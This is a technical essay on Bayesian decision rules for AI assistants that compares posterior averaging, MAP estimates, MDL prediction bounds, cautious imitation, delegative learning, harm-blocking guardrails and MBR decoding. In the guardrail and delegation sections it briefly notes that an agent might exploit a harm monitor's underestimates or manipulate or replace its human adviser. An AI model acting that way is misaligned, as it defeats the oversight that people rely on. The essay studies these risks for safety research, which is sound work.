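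*Derivation.* Suppose 1,000 options have true payoffs that vary around 0 with variance 1, and each option has one score. The highest score is about 4.58 on average. The formula halves it to 2.29, which is the option's average true payoff. If the alternative is a familiar option worth 3, anyone who trusts the raw score will switch and lose 0.71 on average. Both the MAP estimate and the posterior mean prevent this mistake, so the benefit here comes entirely from the prior. If the only task is to choose among the 1,000 options, the prior doesn't change the choice, because halving every score keeps the ranking the same.

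Averaging becomes necessary when some scores are much less reliable than others and nobody knows which. In one example from the *AISC team report*, each error is Gaussian, with a standard deviation drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 0.3. A very high score is then more likely to come from a large error than from a large payoff. The report finds that the expected payoff eventually stops rising with the score and falls back towards the prior mean.

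*Derivation.* The MAP estimate does not account for this at all. Some errors have a standard deviation close to zero, so the density of the error grows without limit as the error approaches zero. The posterior density of the payoff is therefore infinite where the payoff equals the score, so the MAP estimate is the raw score, however high that is. The posterior means below come from numerical integration, with a standard Gaussian prior for the payoffs.

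| Case | Raw score | MAP estimate | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of equal size, best of 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Errors of unknown size | 3 | 3 | 2.3 |
| Errors of unknown size | 10 | 10 | 1.1 |

An assistant that follows the MAP estimate prefers the option that scores 10 to the one that scores 3, even though the option that scores 3 is worth twice as much in expectation. Both estimates use the same correct prior, so the whole difference in the last two rows comes from averaging.

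### Where the average can still fail

All of this assumes that the prior is right. Suppose an analyst believes the true payoffs of the 1,000 options have variance 4 when the variance is actually 1. The formula then multiplies the top score by 0.8 and predicts 3.67 for an option that pays 2.29 on average, so the assistant again gives up the familiar option worth 3. The *AISC team report* calls this a second-level Goodhart's law, because maximising an expected payoff under an imperfect posterior is itself optimising a proxy. The team hopes the gap is smaller at this level, and doubts that adding another layer of uncertainty about the posterior would help.

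Demski once held that Bayesian reasoning defeats the purely random form of the law, but he retracts that view in the essay. His main point is that the guarantee holds only if reality behaves as though it were drawn from the prior. A common weaker assumption is that at least one of the candidate hypotheses is true, but even that isn't guaranteed for a machine much simpler than the world. If the assumption fails, a system that updates in a Bayesian way may repeatedly overestimate how good its choices are. Demski would rather require *calibration*, meaning that nobody could improve the predictions by systematically adjusting them up or down. He adds that calibration on ordinary cases gives little protection in extreme ones, where the system has hardly any experience.

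He also objects that the true account can lose out even if it is on the list. Its probability determines the rate at which the system trades it off against other accounts, and does not reserve it a share of the result. In his rough analysis, an account needs a probability above one half to be sure of any consideration. *Derivation.* Let payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and let some action pay 1 under an account with probability $w$. That action is worth at least $w$ in expectation. If the posterior decision pays $x$ under the account, it is worth at most $wx+(1-w)$. It must be worth at least $w$, so

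$$x\ge\frac{2w-1}{w}.$$

The guarantee is one third at $w=0.6$ and disappears at $w=0.5$. The sandwich van is an example, since it gives a spice lover no payoff even though a love of spice is the most probable explanation of the person's choices.

This limits what averaging can guarantee, but it hardly favours the MAP decision, which gives weight only to the most probable account. Armstrong replied to Demski that the sacrifice is likely only if payoffs are roughly linear in resources. If losing something essential makes the payoff collapse under the true account, even a small probability for that account will deter the system from making the sacrifice. The fishless caterer example, with its penalty of 50, worked this way. Demski agreed that further assumptions were needed but was unsure that this was the right one. He suggested that accounts fitted to the same data will tend to agree, which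 makes it harder to serve most of them while failing one completely.

A more cautious rule ignores the probabilities and maximises the worst payoff over all accounts. Armstrong argues against this minimum rule in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. With the three lunch accounts it picks the food hall, which seems sensible, but it would still prefer the food hall to the curry house if the food hall's payoff were 0.01 and the spice account had a probability of 0.999. Armstrong's general argument is that anyone with a good reason for such caution can include that reason in the accounts and their payoffs, and then weigh it against everything else. A commenter on the essay points out an exception for cases where an opponent chooses the worst case on purpose, as when someone lays mines along the most likely routes. Game theory is then the right tool, and its answer is much like that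 of the minimum rule.

Armstrong accepts that averaging over the accounts cannot protect something that none of them includes. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the person has a severe allergy, which would give the food hall a payoff of −50 and the three specialised places a payoff of 0. Including this account lowers the food hall's expected payoff from 0.7 to $0.98\times0.7-0.02\times50\approx-0.31$. If the assistant cannot ask, the posterior decision becomes the curry house, the same as the MAP decision. If nobody lists the allergy, the posterior decision is the food hall, with an apparent payoff of 0.7, and the MAP decision is safer by luck.

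## Choosing among many candidate models of the person

Realistic lists of candidate models have more than three entries. The flight-booking task had 624 types of traveller, and a list of every computer program that predicts choices would be infinite. Suppose a system holds a finite or countable list of models, each of which gives the probability of the person's next pick after any record of earlier picks. The picks need not be independent, so a model can describe a person who tires of curry after a week. Each model $\nu$ has a prior weight $w_\nu$, and the weights add up to one. Suppose also that the true model $\mu$ is on the list, with prior weight $w$. None of the guarantees below holds as stated without this assumption.

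The system predicts the person's choice, observes it, updates the posterior and predicts again. Both rules eventually predict well, but the MAP rule can make far more bad predictions first.

### The bound for averaging

The *posterior mixture* gives a record $x$ the probability $\xi(x)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x)$. Its prediction for the next pick is the average of the models' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. When payoffs are linear in the choice distribution, the best action under this prediction is the posterior decision.

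Let $s_t$ be the squared error of the prediction before pick $t$, added up over all outcomes. The expected total satisfies

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} E[s_t]\le\ln\frac1w\qquad\text{for every } n.$$

Poland and Hutter, in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, credit the result to Ray Solomonoff, who found it in 1978 for a list of all programs. The proof is short. At each step, the squared error is at most the KL divergence from the true probabilities to the predicted ones. The probability of a record is the product of its step-by-step probabilities, so the expected divergences add up to

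$$E\ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})},$$

where $x_{1:n}$ is the record of the first $n$ picks. The mixture contains $w\mu$ as one of its terms, so $\xi(x_{1:n})\ge w\,\mu(x_{1:n})$. The ratio is therefore at most $1/w$, and its logarithm at most $\ln(1/w)$.

This bound holds for each person on the list, whereas the optimality theorem for the posterior decision averages over people drawn from the prior. The bound is weaker for people with a low prior weight, and it doesn't depend on the number of outcomes. For the 624 equally likely travellers, the total is at most $\ln 624\approx 6.4$, and doubling the list would add only about 0.7 to this limit.

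### The bound for a single model

The MAP estimate is the model with the largest product $w_\nu\,\nu(x)$. Equivalently, it minimises $-\log_2 w_\nu-\log_2\nu(x)$, the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the number needed to describe the data given the model. Information theorists therefore call the method *minimum description length* (MDL), although some reserve the name for stricter versions.

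Write $\varrho(x)$ for the largest product. It is also at least $w\,\mu(x)$, so one might expect the same bound. The difficulty is that the best model can depend on which pick comes next. Poland and Hutter first analyse a *dynamic* predictor, which finds the best model separately for each possible next pick $a$ and scores that pick by $\varrho(xa)/\varrho(x)$. These scores can add up to more than one, and the predictor has to rescale them. The expected excess, summed over all time, can be as large as about $1/w$. The total squared error is then at most

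$$\frac1w+\ln\frac1w.$$

The ordinary MAP rule, which Poland and Hutter call *static*, selects one model and uses its predictions for every outcome. *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) gives a bound of $21/w$ for this rule. The bound still holds if the menu changes arbitrarily from one choice to the next, as it does in most real choice data.

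Suppose the true model takes 20 bits to describe, so that $w=2^{-20}$. The bound on the total is then about 14 for the posterior mixture and about 1.05 million for the dynamic MAP predictor. Each further bit adds about 0.7 to the mixture's bound and doubles the MAP bound. Dividing either bound by $0.1^2$ limits the expected number of predictions that miss an outcome's true probability by more than 0.1, to about 1,400 for the mixture and 105 million for dynamic MAP.

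### The diner who never switches

Poland and Hutter give an example where the error matches the $1/w$ upper bound up to a constant factor. Translated to lunch choices, a person always orders curry, and there are $N$ equally weighted models of that person. The true model predicts curry every day. Under each of the others, the person switches permanently from curry to pasta on a different day, from day 1 to day $N-1$.

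Each curry lunch refutes only the model with the switch on that day, and the remaining models all tie for most probable. Before every lunch, one of them predicts pasta with certainty and the rest predict curry, so the dynamic predictor gives each dish a probability of one half. Its squared error is $\tfrac12$ a day for $N-1$ days, which totals about 524,000 when $N=2^{20}$.

*Derivation.* The ordinary MAP rule can do even worse. Suppose the prior favours earlier switches by one part in a trillion. The most probable surviving model is then always the one in which the switch happens today, so the system predicts pasta every day for about 2,870 years and is wrong every time. The posterior mixture gives today's switch a probability of only about $1/k$ when $k$ models survive. Its squared error is $2/k^2$, and these errors add up to about 1.3 however long the list of models is.

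Suppose the task is to guess the dish, with a payoff of 1 for a correct guess. For the person who never switches, the MAP decision has a total regret of $N-1$, or about a million, while the posterior decision is wrong once, when only two models remain. Averaged over everyone on the list, the MAP decision makes about 524,000 wrong guesses and the posterior decision makes just under one.

The MAP rule shows the same weakness in the sandwich van example. Nearly all the surviving models predict curry, but the rule follows the one that doesn't. If the tiny tilt in the prior favoured later switches instead, the MAP rule would expect curry every day and do as well as the posterior decision. A difference of one part in a trillion in the prior, which is too small for anyone to justify, therefore changes the result by a million lunches.

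### When the MAP rule does about as well

The MAP rule can also go wrong when a person chooses independently each day, as Poland and Hutter (2006) show in *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences*. Suppose someone picks curry half the time and pasta otherwise. In the rival models, the probability of curry is $\tfrac34,\tfrac58,\tfrac9{16}$ and so on, each half as far from $\tfrac12$ as the last. All the models have the same prior weight $w$. Whenever curry makes up slightly more than half the record, some rival fits better than the true model, and the MAP rule selects it. The total squared error in the probability of curry is at least $(1/w-5)/84$, or about 12,500 at $w=2^{-20}$.

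But this error takes an absurdly long time to build up. *Derivation.* Distinguishing the $k$th rival from the truth takes on the order of $4^k$ picks, so in the first 10,000 picks only about the first eight of the million rivals matter. Poland and Hutter also prove that, when picks are independent, the expected squared error after $n$ of them is at most

$$\frac1n\left(\tfrac12\ln\tfrac1w+\sqrt{2\ln\tfrac1w\,\ln n}+6\ln n\right).$$

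At $w=2^{-20}$ and $n=10{,}000$ this is below 0.008, so the typical error in the probability of curry is below 0.09. For such a person the MAP rule is adequate at any one time, even though its total error over all time is very large. The diner who never switches is different because the errors start on the first day.

The total error also stays small if close rivals have little prior weight. Specifically, a model with weight $2^{-j}$ must differ from the truth by at least $2^{-aj-b}$, for some constants $a$ and $b$. The total error is then at most a constant times $\log_2(1/w)$, much like the bound for the mixture. For example, the list could contain every finite binary fraction, with weight at most $2^{-n}$ for a fraction of $n$ digits. The constant from the proof is very large, but in numerical simulations with a similar prior the total error was at most $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(1/w)$, or 10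 for a model of 20 bits. The near-fair rivals break the condition because the millionth has the same weight as the first.

The MAP rule is also safe when there are few candidates, because with $N$ candidate probabilities its total error is at most a constant times $N+\log_2(1/w)$. For smooth continuous families with independent picks and a suitable prior, the errors of both rules grow only like $\ln n$.

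Poland and Hutter (2004), in *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences*, interpret conditions like these as prior knowledge. Someone who uses the MAP rule has to arrange the candidate models and their weights carefully, whereas the mixture's bound holds for any arrangement. They prove the favourable cases for choices between two outcomes and argue that the results extend to more than two, but they do not give a full proof of the extension.

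### From prediction error to regret

*Derivation.* With payoffs between 0 and 1, regret is again at most the $\ell_1$ error of the prediction, and so at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. The mixture's expected divergences add up to at most $\ln(1/w)$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the posterior decision's average expected regret over $n$ decisions is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/w)}{n}}.$$

The same argument fails for the ordinary MAP rule. After a run of curry lunches, it may select a model in which the person never orders pasta, and the KL divergence is then infinite. The *Hellinger distance* avoids the problem, because it compares the square roots of the probabilities and is always finite. Poland and Hutter's bound of $21/w$ also applies to the total squared Hellinger distance. The $\ell_1$ distance is at most twice the Hellinger distance, so the MAP decision's average expected regret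 is at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{21}{wn}}.$$

| Rule, with $w=2^{-20}$ | Decisions before the regret bound falls below 1 | Decisions before it falls to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior decision | 28 | 11,000 |
| MAP decision | 88 million | 35 billion |

The second row may be pessimistic by a large factor, but the MAP rule still performs poorly. Its average regret for the person who never switches stays above 0.05 for 21 million decisions. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, derive regret bounds for arbitrary loss functions from the same kind of error bounds.

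### An imitator that asks when the models disagree

In all these results, the system sees every pick and its own actions don't change what happens next. Neither is true when a system acts in the person's place. One mistake can put it in a situation the person would have avoided, where the record of the person's past picks is little help.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator for a world that never resets. It keeps a posterior over models of the person. At each step, it shortlists every model whose posterior probability is at least $\eta$ times the combined probability of all models that are at least as probable, including itself. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any shortlisted model gives to it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the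 person to act. At $\eta=1$ the shortlist contains only the MAP estimate, so the imitator never asks.

The test case is a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as a Michelin star, and for each client the agent picks each feature with a fixed probability of one third, two thirds or one. That gives $3^{12}$ models, about half a million. At one point, the most probable model gave a certain combination for the second client a probability of 0.22, so a MAP imitator would have recommended it 22% of the time. The cautious imitator recommended it on its own only 11% of the time, because the lowest probability from any shortlisted model was 0.11.

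With $\eta=10^{-14}$, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps across 20 runs, and no client ever quit. Only three steps in eight involve a client, so it asked for help with about 4% of the recommendations.

If the true model is on the list and its prior weight $w$ is greater than $\eta$, it stays on the shortlist forever with probability at least $1-\eta/w$. The reciprocal of its posterior probability starts at $1/w$ and never increases in expectation, so the chance that this reciprocal ever reaches $1/\eta$ is at most $\eta/w$. As long as the reciprocal stays below $1/\eta$, the true model's posterior probability is above $\eta$, which is enough to keep it on the shortlist.

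If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and there are $M$ possible actions, Cohen and colleagues prove that

$$E\sum_t\theta_t^3\le\frac{M}{\eta^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

The imitator may ask infinitely many times, but it asks less and less often. Since $\eta$ must be below $w$, the bound grows at least like $1/w^4$. Cohen and colleagues note that even the factor $1/w$ resembles the MAP bounds rather than the logarithmic bounds for mixtures, and they don't know whether this dependence can be improved. *Derivation.* For the travel agent, with equal prior weights, the right-hand side is about $2\times10^{50}$. The left-hand side cannot exceed 32,768, the number of steps, so the theorem does not explain why the imitator asked so rarely.

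Cohen and colleagues also prove that events that are very unlikely when the person acts remain unlikely when the imitator does, provided the world responds to an action in the same way whoever takes it. The result covers disasters of any size because it bounds their probability without assuming how bad they are. But the bound is extremely loose. We can derive from it that with $w=2^{-20}$, $\eta=w/100$ and two actions, the person's own probability of causing the event must be below about $e^{-39\text{ billion}}$ before the bound drops below 1, even for a single step.

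One proposal is to have the person act for a while at the start, so that the true model has a larger weight when the imitator takes over. This works if many models soon make wrong predictions, but it hardly works if the models fail one at a time, as with the diner who never switches.

The result also doesn't include a way to choose $\eta$, which requires an estimate of $w$ that may be impossible to obtain. The aim is to act as the person would, so if the person often picks the wrong lunch, a perfect imitator does too and has the same regret.

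### Delegating to an adviser

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy aims for low regret instead of imitation. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) addresses what she calls *traps*, states from which the agent can never recover, so that its regret grows in proportion to time. Suppose one button is fatal in one possible world and essential in another, and the two worlds look identical until somebody presses it. The agent then cannot guarantee low regret, however cautiously it learns. Kosoy's solution is to add an adviser who knows which world the agent is in. At any step the agent may delegate the choice of action to the adviser and observe what the adviser does.

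In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the agent doesn't know the reward function either, so it also uses the adviser's actions as evidence of what people want. The agent averages over the hypotheses that remain plausible, and delegates to the adviser when the expected loss of each of its own actions is too high.

The adviser may make mistakes if bad ones are rare enough, and a comment on the essay works out how rare. Let $t$ be the length of the planning horizon, and let $\beta$ measure how reliably the adviser avoids losses. Suppose the agent delegates whenever the expected loss from acting exceeds $\beta^{-1}t^{-1/x}$, where $x$ is a parameter to be chosen. Its own actions then lose about $\beta^{-1}t^{1-1/x}$ in total. It delegates about $t^{2/x}$ times and loses about $\beta^{-1}$ each time, including the risk that the adviser walks into a trap. The two losses balance at $x=3$,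 where both are of order $\beta^{-1}t^{2/3}$. For the total to vanish, $\beta$ must grow faster than $t^{2/3}$, so an agent that plans further ahead needs a more reliable adviser.

For a list of $N$ equally likely hypotheses with finitely many states, Kosoy has an explicit regret bound. It assumes that the adviser never takes an action that sacrifices long-run value, and takes an optimal action with probability above $\epsilon$. With $M$ actions and a planning horizon of $T$ steps, the regret per step is at most

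$$C\left(\frac{N^6\ln N\,(1/\epsilon+M)\,\tau}{T}\right)^{1/4},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\tau$ reflects how long the world takes to settle into its long-run pattern. A worse adviser has a smaller $\epsilon$ and makes the bound larger, but the number of hypotheses matters far more. Doubling $N$ requires a horizon more than 64 times as long for the same regret. With 624 hypotheses, $N^6\ln N$ is about $4\times10^{17}$, so unless $C$ is tiny the bound is uninformative for any realistic horizon. It establishes that learning without falling into traps is possible, and says little about the speed.

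The assumptions about the adviser are also demanding, and Kosoy herself calls them "unrealistically strong". If the adviser has only beliefs about the world, the agent does as well as those beliefs allow, provided they can rightly be regarded as calibrated. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also allows for an adviser whom the agent could manipulate or replace, but the adviser must then avoid this corruption as if the agent would afterwards follow the worst possible policy.

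### Blocking actions that a plausible theory calls harmful

A system can also use the posterior only to veto dangerous actions, while something else chooses among the rest. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) take this approach in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* Each of their candidate models, which they call theories, gives a probability that an action causes harm. One of the theories gives the true probability, but nobody knows which. A *guardrail* blocks an action if an upper estimate of its harm probability exceeds a threshold.

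When the data are independent draws from one distribution, the guardrail can use the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm probability. With enough data, the harm probability this theory predicts is at least as high as the true probability. The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed.

For data of any kind, Bengio and colleagues use the same shortlist as the imitator. If $\eta<\delta w$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory is always on the shortlist, so the true harm probability never exceeds the highest one on the shortlist, at any time and for any action. At $w=2^{-20}$ and $\delta=0.05$, $\eta$ must be below $5\times10^{-8}$, so a single theory with a posterior probability of one in twenty million can block an action. An assistant with this guardrail would refuse the food hall because of the 2% chance of a severe allergy,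 as an assistant using the average would, but it would also refuse if the chance were one in ten million.

The experiment tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms and 1,024 theories about how the arms pay out. The machine explodes if a payout is too high, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous. Each setting ran for 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls.

| Guardrail | Result |
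|---|---|
| Shortlist with $\eta$ near 1, close to the MAP rule | Rarely blocks an arm, frequent explosions |
| Shortlist with $\eta$ near 0 | Blocks almost everything, few explosions and little reward |
| Shortlist with intermediate $\eta$ | Similar to the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Posterior average of the harm probability | No explosions at strict thresholds, frequent explosions at loose ones |

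With $\eta$ near 1, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of an arm whose true chance of exploding was one half. This is good evidence against using the MAP estimate to judge safety. The evidence for preferring the shortlist to plain averaging is weaker. Averaging has no guarantee for each individual theory, but in this experiment it did about as well as the shortlist at moderate settings, and it does not require choosing $\eta$.

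The bound does not limit how often the guardrail will block harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, since some simple theory may fit any amount of data and still predict harm where there is none. Finding the shortlist is also much harder than approximating the posterior, and a neural network that estimates the harm probability will make errors. The agent might learn to look for actions whose danger the network underestimates.

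## The most likely response or the one with the highest expected agreement

Even a system that is certain which account of the person is true still has to pick a response. MAP decoding picks the most probable one, while *minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding* picks the one that agrees best, on average, with everything the person might say. If $u(y,y')$, between 0 and 1, measures how well response $y$ agrees with response $y'$, MBR decoding maximises

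$$u_h(y)=\sum_{y'}P_{\text{human}}(y')\,u(y,y').$$

The rule comes from speech recognition. According to *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (2026), Goel and Byrne used it in 2000 to choose the transcript with the fewest expected word errors, and Kumar and Byrne introduced it to machine translation in 2004. Text generators more often use shortcuts such as beam search, which extends a few of the most probable partial responses one word at a time. *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) describes these shortcuts as approximations to MAP decoding.

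### Eight ways to ask for curry

Suppose the assistant answers a daily message asking what the person wants for lunch. The person would reply "Nothing today" with probability 0.2, and would otherwise ask for curry in one of eight wordings, such as "Curry, please" or "A curry for me", each with probability 0.1. Any two different curry wordings have an agreement of 0.9, "Nothing today" has an agreement of 0 with each of them, and every response has an agreement of 1 with itself.

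The most probable response is "Nothing today", so MAP decoding selects it, although its expected agreement is only 0.2. Each curry wording has an expected agreement of $0.1\times1+0.7\times0.9=0.73$, so MBR decoding selects one of those. The person wants lunch four days in five, and MAP decoding selects the refusal only because they have one way of declining and eight ways of accepting.

*Derivation.* If the agreement between two curry wordings were $s$ instead of 0.9, a curry wording would score $0.1+0.7s$. This exceeds 0.2 whenever $s$ is above $1/7$, so even weak agreement can change the choice. At $s=0$ only an exact match counts, as in the labelling problem, and the two rules are the same.

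Real text has many paraphrases. Kumar and Byrne found the largest gains from MBR decoding where several near-equivalent translations were all highly probable. Eikema and Aziz argued in 2020 that a well-trained model spreads its probability over so many paraphrases that the most probable sentence cannot represent them.

MBR decoding depends on a good measure of agreement. A measure that counts shared words would rate "No curry today" as close to "Curry today". Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, stress that the rule is optimal only for the utility function it uses. In their experiments on tutoring and peer review, they scored each response against a short list of teaching strategies or review scores, each weighted by its probability, instead of against other responses. This could improve the responses. A more cautious rule, which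 maximised the utility in the worst plausible case, sometimes made them worse by favouring generic text.

### From human responses to a sampled choice

No system has access to $P_{\text{human}}$, so Ichihara and colleagues analyse one that works from samples in two stages. First, it builds a model distribution $P_{\text{model}}$ from $|D|$ observed human responses. Then it draws $n$ responses from the model, scores each candidate by its average agreement with those draws, and picks the candidate with the highest score. The choice data are now the $|D|$ human responses, while the $n$ draws come from the model and require only computing time.

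Let $u_m(y)$ be the expected agreement under the model, $\hat u(y)$ the average over the $n$ draws, $y^*$ the best response under $P_{\text{human}}$, and $\hat y$ the response chosen. The regret is $u_h(y^*)-u_h(\hat y)$, and it is at most

$$\big[u_h(y^*)-u_m(y^*)\big]+\big[u_m(y^*)-\hat u(y^*)\big]+\big[\hat u(\hat y)-u_m(\hat y)\big]+\big[u_m(\hat y)-u_h(\hat y)\big].$$

The two outer terms measure how far the model is from the person, and the two inner terms measure sampling error. The bound omits a fifth term, $\hat u(y^*)-\hat u(\hat y)$, because it cannot be positive if $y^*$ is among the candidates.

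Ichihara and colleagues use three assumptions, though not all of them in every theorem:

- Agreement is an inner product, $u(y,y')=\alpha(y)^{\mathsf T}\alpha(y')$, where the *embedding* $\alpha(y)$ represents a response as a list of $d$ numbers.
- Replacing $y'$ with $y''$ changes its agreement with any response by at most a cost $C(y',y'')$.
- The model is simply the observed frequencies of the $|D|$ human responses.

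The first assumption holds for some common measures, such as a version of BERTScore, but not for COMET and MetricX, two leading measures of translation quality. An inner product of this kind is also symmetric, but standard measures such as BLEU can depend on which text is the reference, as *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* points out.

Under the second assumption, the outer terms for any model add up to at most twice the *Wasserstein distance* between $P_{\text{human}}$ and $P_{\text{model}}$, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move between responses to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the model has the right probability for "Nothing today" but puts the remaining 0.8 on a single curry wording. Turning $P_{\text{model}}$ into $P_{\text{human}}$ then requires moving 0.7 to the other seven wordings, each 0.1 away, so the Wasserstein distance is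 0.07 and the bound on the outer terms is 0.14. The $\ell_1$ distance, which ignores similarity, would give a bound of 1.4. The two bounds are the same when all different responses are 1 apart.

In practice nobody can compute the Wasserstein distance over all possible sentences, but some evidence suggests that closeness to the true distribution matters. In *On the True Distribution Approximation of Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding*, Ohashi, Honda and colleagues (2024) scored how anomalous responses were relative to the samples and found that the scores correlated with the performance of MBR decoding.

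The third assumption is far from how developers train language models, and Ichihara and colleagues expect real models to do better than this simple one. Under this assumption, the model equals the MAP estimate of the choice distribution with a uniform prior, so both decoding rules start from that estimate.

### Why the number of responses drops out

There are far more possible sentences than samples, so a bound that grew with the number of sentences would be useless. The inner product avoids this. Let $\bar\alpha$ be the average embedding of the $n$ draws and $\mu$ the average embedding under the model. For every response $y$,

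$$\hat u(y)-u_m(y)=\alpha(y)^{\mathsf T}(\bar\alpha-\mu).$$

The error in every possible response's score comes from the same $d$ numbers, $\bar\alpha-\mu$, so if the average embedding is accurate, the system scores a million responses as reliably as ten.

Ichihara and colleagues bound this error using *Rademacher complexity*, a measure of how well a family of functions can fit random noise. For $d\ge4$, they prove the bounds below, each of which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$.

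| Rule | Unit of regret | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| MBR decoding | Expected agreement | $4\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}+4\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lvert D\rvert}}+\frac{36}{n}\sqrt{d\ln d}$ |
| MAP decoding | Probability | $8\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}+8\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lvert D\rvert}}$ |

The regret in the second row is $P_{\text{human}}$ of the most probable response minus $P_{\text{human}}$ of the response chosen. The bound on this regret also doesn't depend on the number of responses, but for a different reason. If the responses are listed in any fixed order, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the error in all the running totals of probability at once. The probability of a single response is the difference between two neighbouring totals, so its error is at most twice that limit.

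A wrong measure of agreement adds an error that more samples cannot remove. Ichihara and colleagues bound this error by $2d$ times the largest error in the embeddings.

### The simulations

Ichihara and colleagues simulated 10,000 possible responses with $d=4$ and $\delta$ set to 0.01 or 0.1. They drew an uneven human distribution at random and built the model from samples of it. The first simulation used 500 model samples and up to 1,000 human responses, the second up to 500 model samples and 5,000 human responses, and the third 500 model samples and up to 10,000 human responses. They describe the bound in the first simulation as tight and report that the gap between the bound and the actual regret closes in the other two as the samples increase.

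However, the bounds are high on a scale from 0 to 1. With 500 model samples and 10,000 human responses, the largest numbers used, the formula for MBR decoding gives a bound of 0.50 at $\delta=0.1$ and 0.64 at $\delta=0.01$.

*Derivation.* We can check the first figure with Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all 10,000 responses in both stages. If every response is a candidate, regret is at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4\times10^4/0.1)}{2\times500}}+2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4\times10^4/0.1)}{2\times10^4}}\approx0.28$$

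with probability 0.9. The logarithm of the number of responses therefore costs less here than the term in $d$ that replaces it, even though $d$ is only 4. In the second and third simulations, the utilities were also a symmetric table with ones on the diagonal, and such a table need not come from four-dimensional embeddings. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge among their limitations that they have not proved their bounds tight.

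### Does MBR decoding converge faster?

Ichihara and colleagues conclude from the two bounds that MBR decoding tends to approach its optimum faster than MAP decoding. With a very large $|D|$, the MBR bound is the smaller of the two when

$$n\ge\frac{81\,d\ln d}{\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

For a common embedding size, $d=768$, and $\delta=0.05$, this requires about 138,000 samples per response. MBR decoding generally compares every pair of samples, which would take about 19 billion comparisons. At $n=1{,}000$ the MBR bound is 2.8, which is uninformative because the regret cannot exceed 1. The bound first drops below 1 at about 2,950 samples. The crossover also depends on how Ichihara and colleagues rounded their constants. A shorter Japanese version of the paper, *テキスト生成における最小ベイズリスク復号の理論的な理解に向けて* (2025), gives the MBR bound before rounding. If the MAP bound is also left unrounded, the crossover is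 at about 175,000 samples.

Even beyond the crossover, a smaller upper bound doesn't prove smaller regret, and the two regrets have different units. In the curry example, MAP decoding has zero regret in probability when it sends "Nothing today", but it loses 0.53 in expected agreement. More samples make MAP decoding worse by this measure. With one sample, both rules return the response they drew, so their expected agreement is $0.2\times0.2+0.8\times0.73\approx0.62$. As $n$ grows, the probability that MAP decoding sends "Nothing today" approaches 1, and its expected agreement falls to 0.2. After ten samples, MBR decoding sends "Nothing today" with a probability of only about 0.03, so its expected agreement is about 0.71.

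Regret in probability is also a weak test for long responses. It cannot exceed the probability of the most likely response, which for a paragraph of text may be far below one in a million, so even a nonsensical paragraph would have tiny regret.

The term in $d$ needs a correction too. It comes from a textbook bound on Rademacher complexity that is proportional to the Euclidean length of a list of $n$ utilities. Since each utility can be close to 1, that length can be as much as $\sqrt n$, but the proof uses 1. With the missing $\sqrt n$ restored, the term falls like $1/\sqrt n$, as do the standard bounds in Rebeschini's lecture *Covering Numbers Bounds for Rademacher Complexity. Chaining*. It would then be larger than the rest of the bound at every sample size, and for any practical $\delta$ the crossover would disappear.

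*Derivation.* A simpler proof removes $d$ altogether. Agreement of a response with itself is at most 1, so no embedding is longer than 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no score is off by more than the length of $\bar\alpha-\mu$. The mean square of that length is at most $1/n$, so its average is at most $1/\sqrt n$. Agreement is never negative, so two embeddings are at most $\sqrt2$ apart, and changing one draw moves the length by at most $\sqrt2/n$. McDiarmid's inequality then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

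$$\text{regret}\le\frac{2\big(1+\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}\big)}{\sqrt n}$$

when the model equals the human distribution and every response is a candidate. The observed human responses add a term of the same form with $|D|$ in place of $n$, once each term has $\delta/2$ in place of $\delta$. For $\delta$ up to about 0.2, the total is smaller than the first two terms of the published MBR bound, so that bound is correct in spite of the slip, and its last term is unnecessary.

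The same proof covers MAP decoding, where regret is measured on guessing the person's next pick. Exact agreement is also an inner product, with one coordinate for each response, so the new bound applies unchanged. The values below are for $d=768$, $\delta=0.05$ and a very large $|D|$.

| Samples $n$ | Published MBR bound | Published MAP bound | Bound without $d$, either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
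| 10,000 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.055 |
| 138,000 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.015 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0095 | 0.014 | 0.0055 |

When the last column is included, the two methods tie, so the case for MBR decoding has to rest on what it maximises. The bound is also weak when human data are scarce. With 1,000 human responses, it cannot fall below about 0.17 however many samples the system draws from its model, and with ten responses it is above 1.

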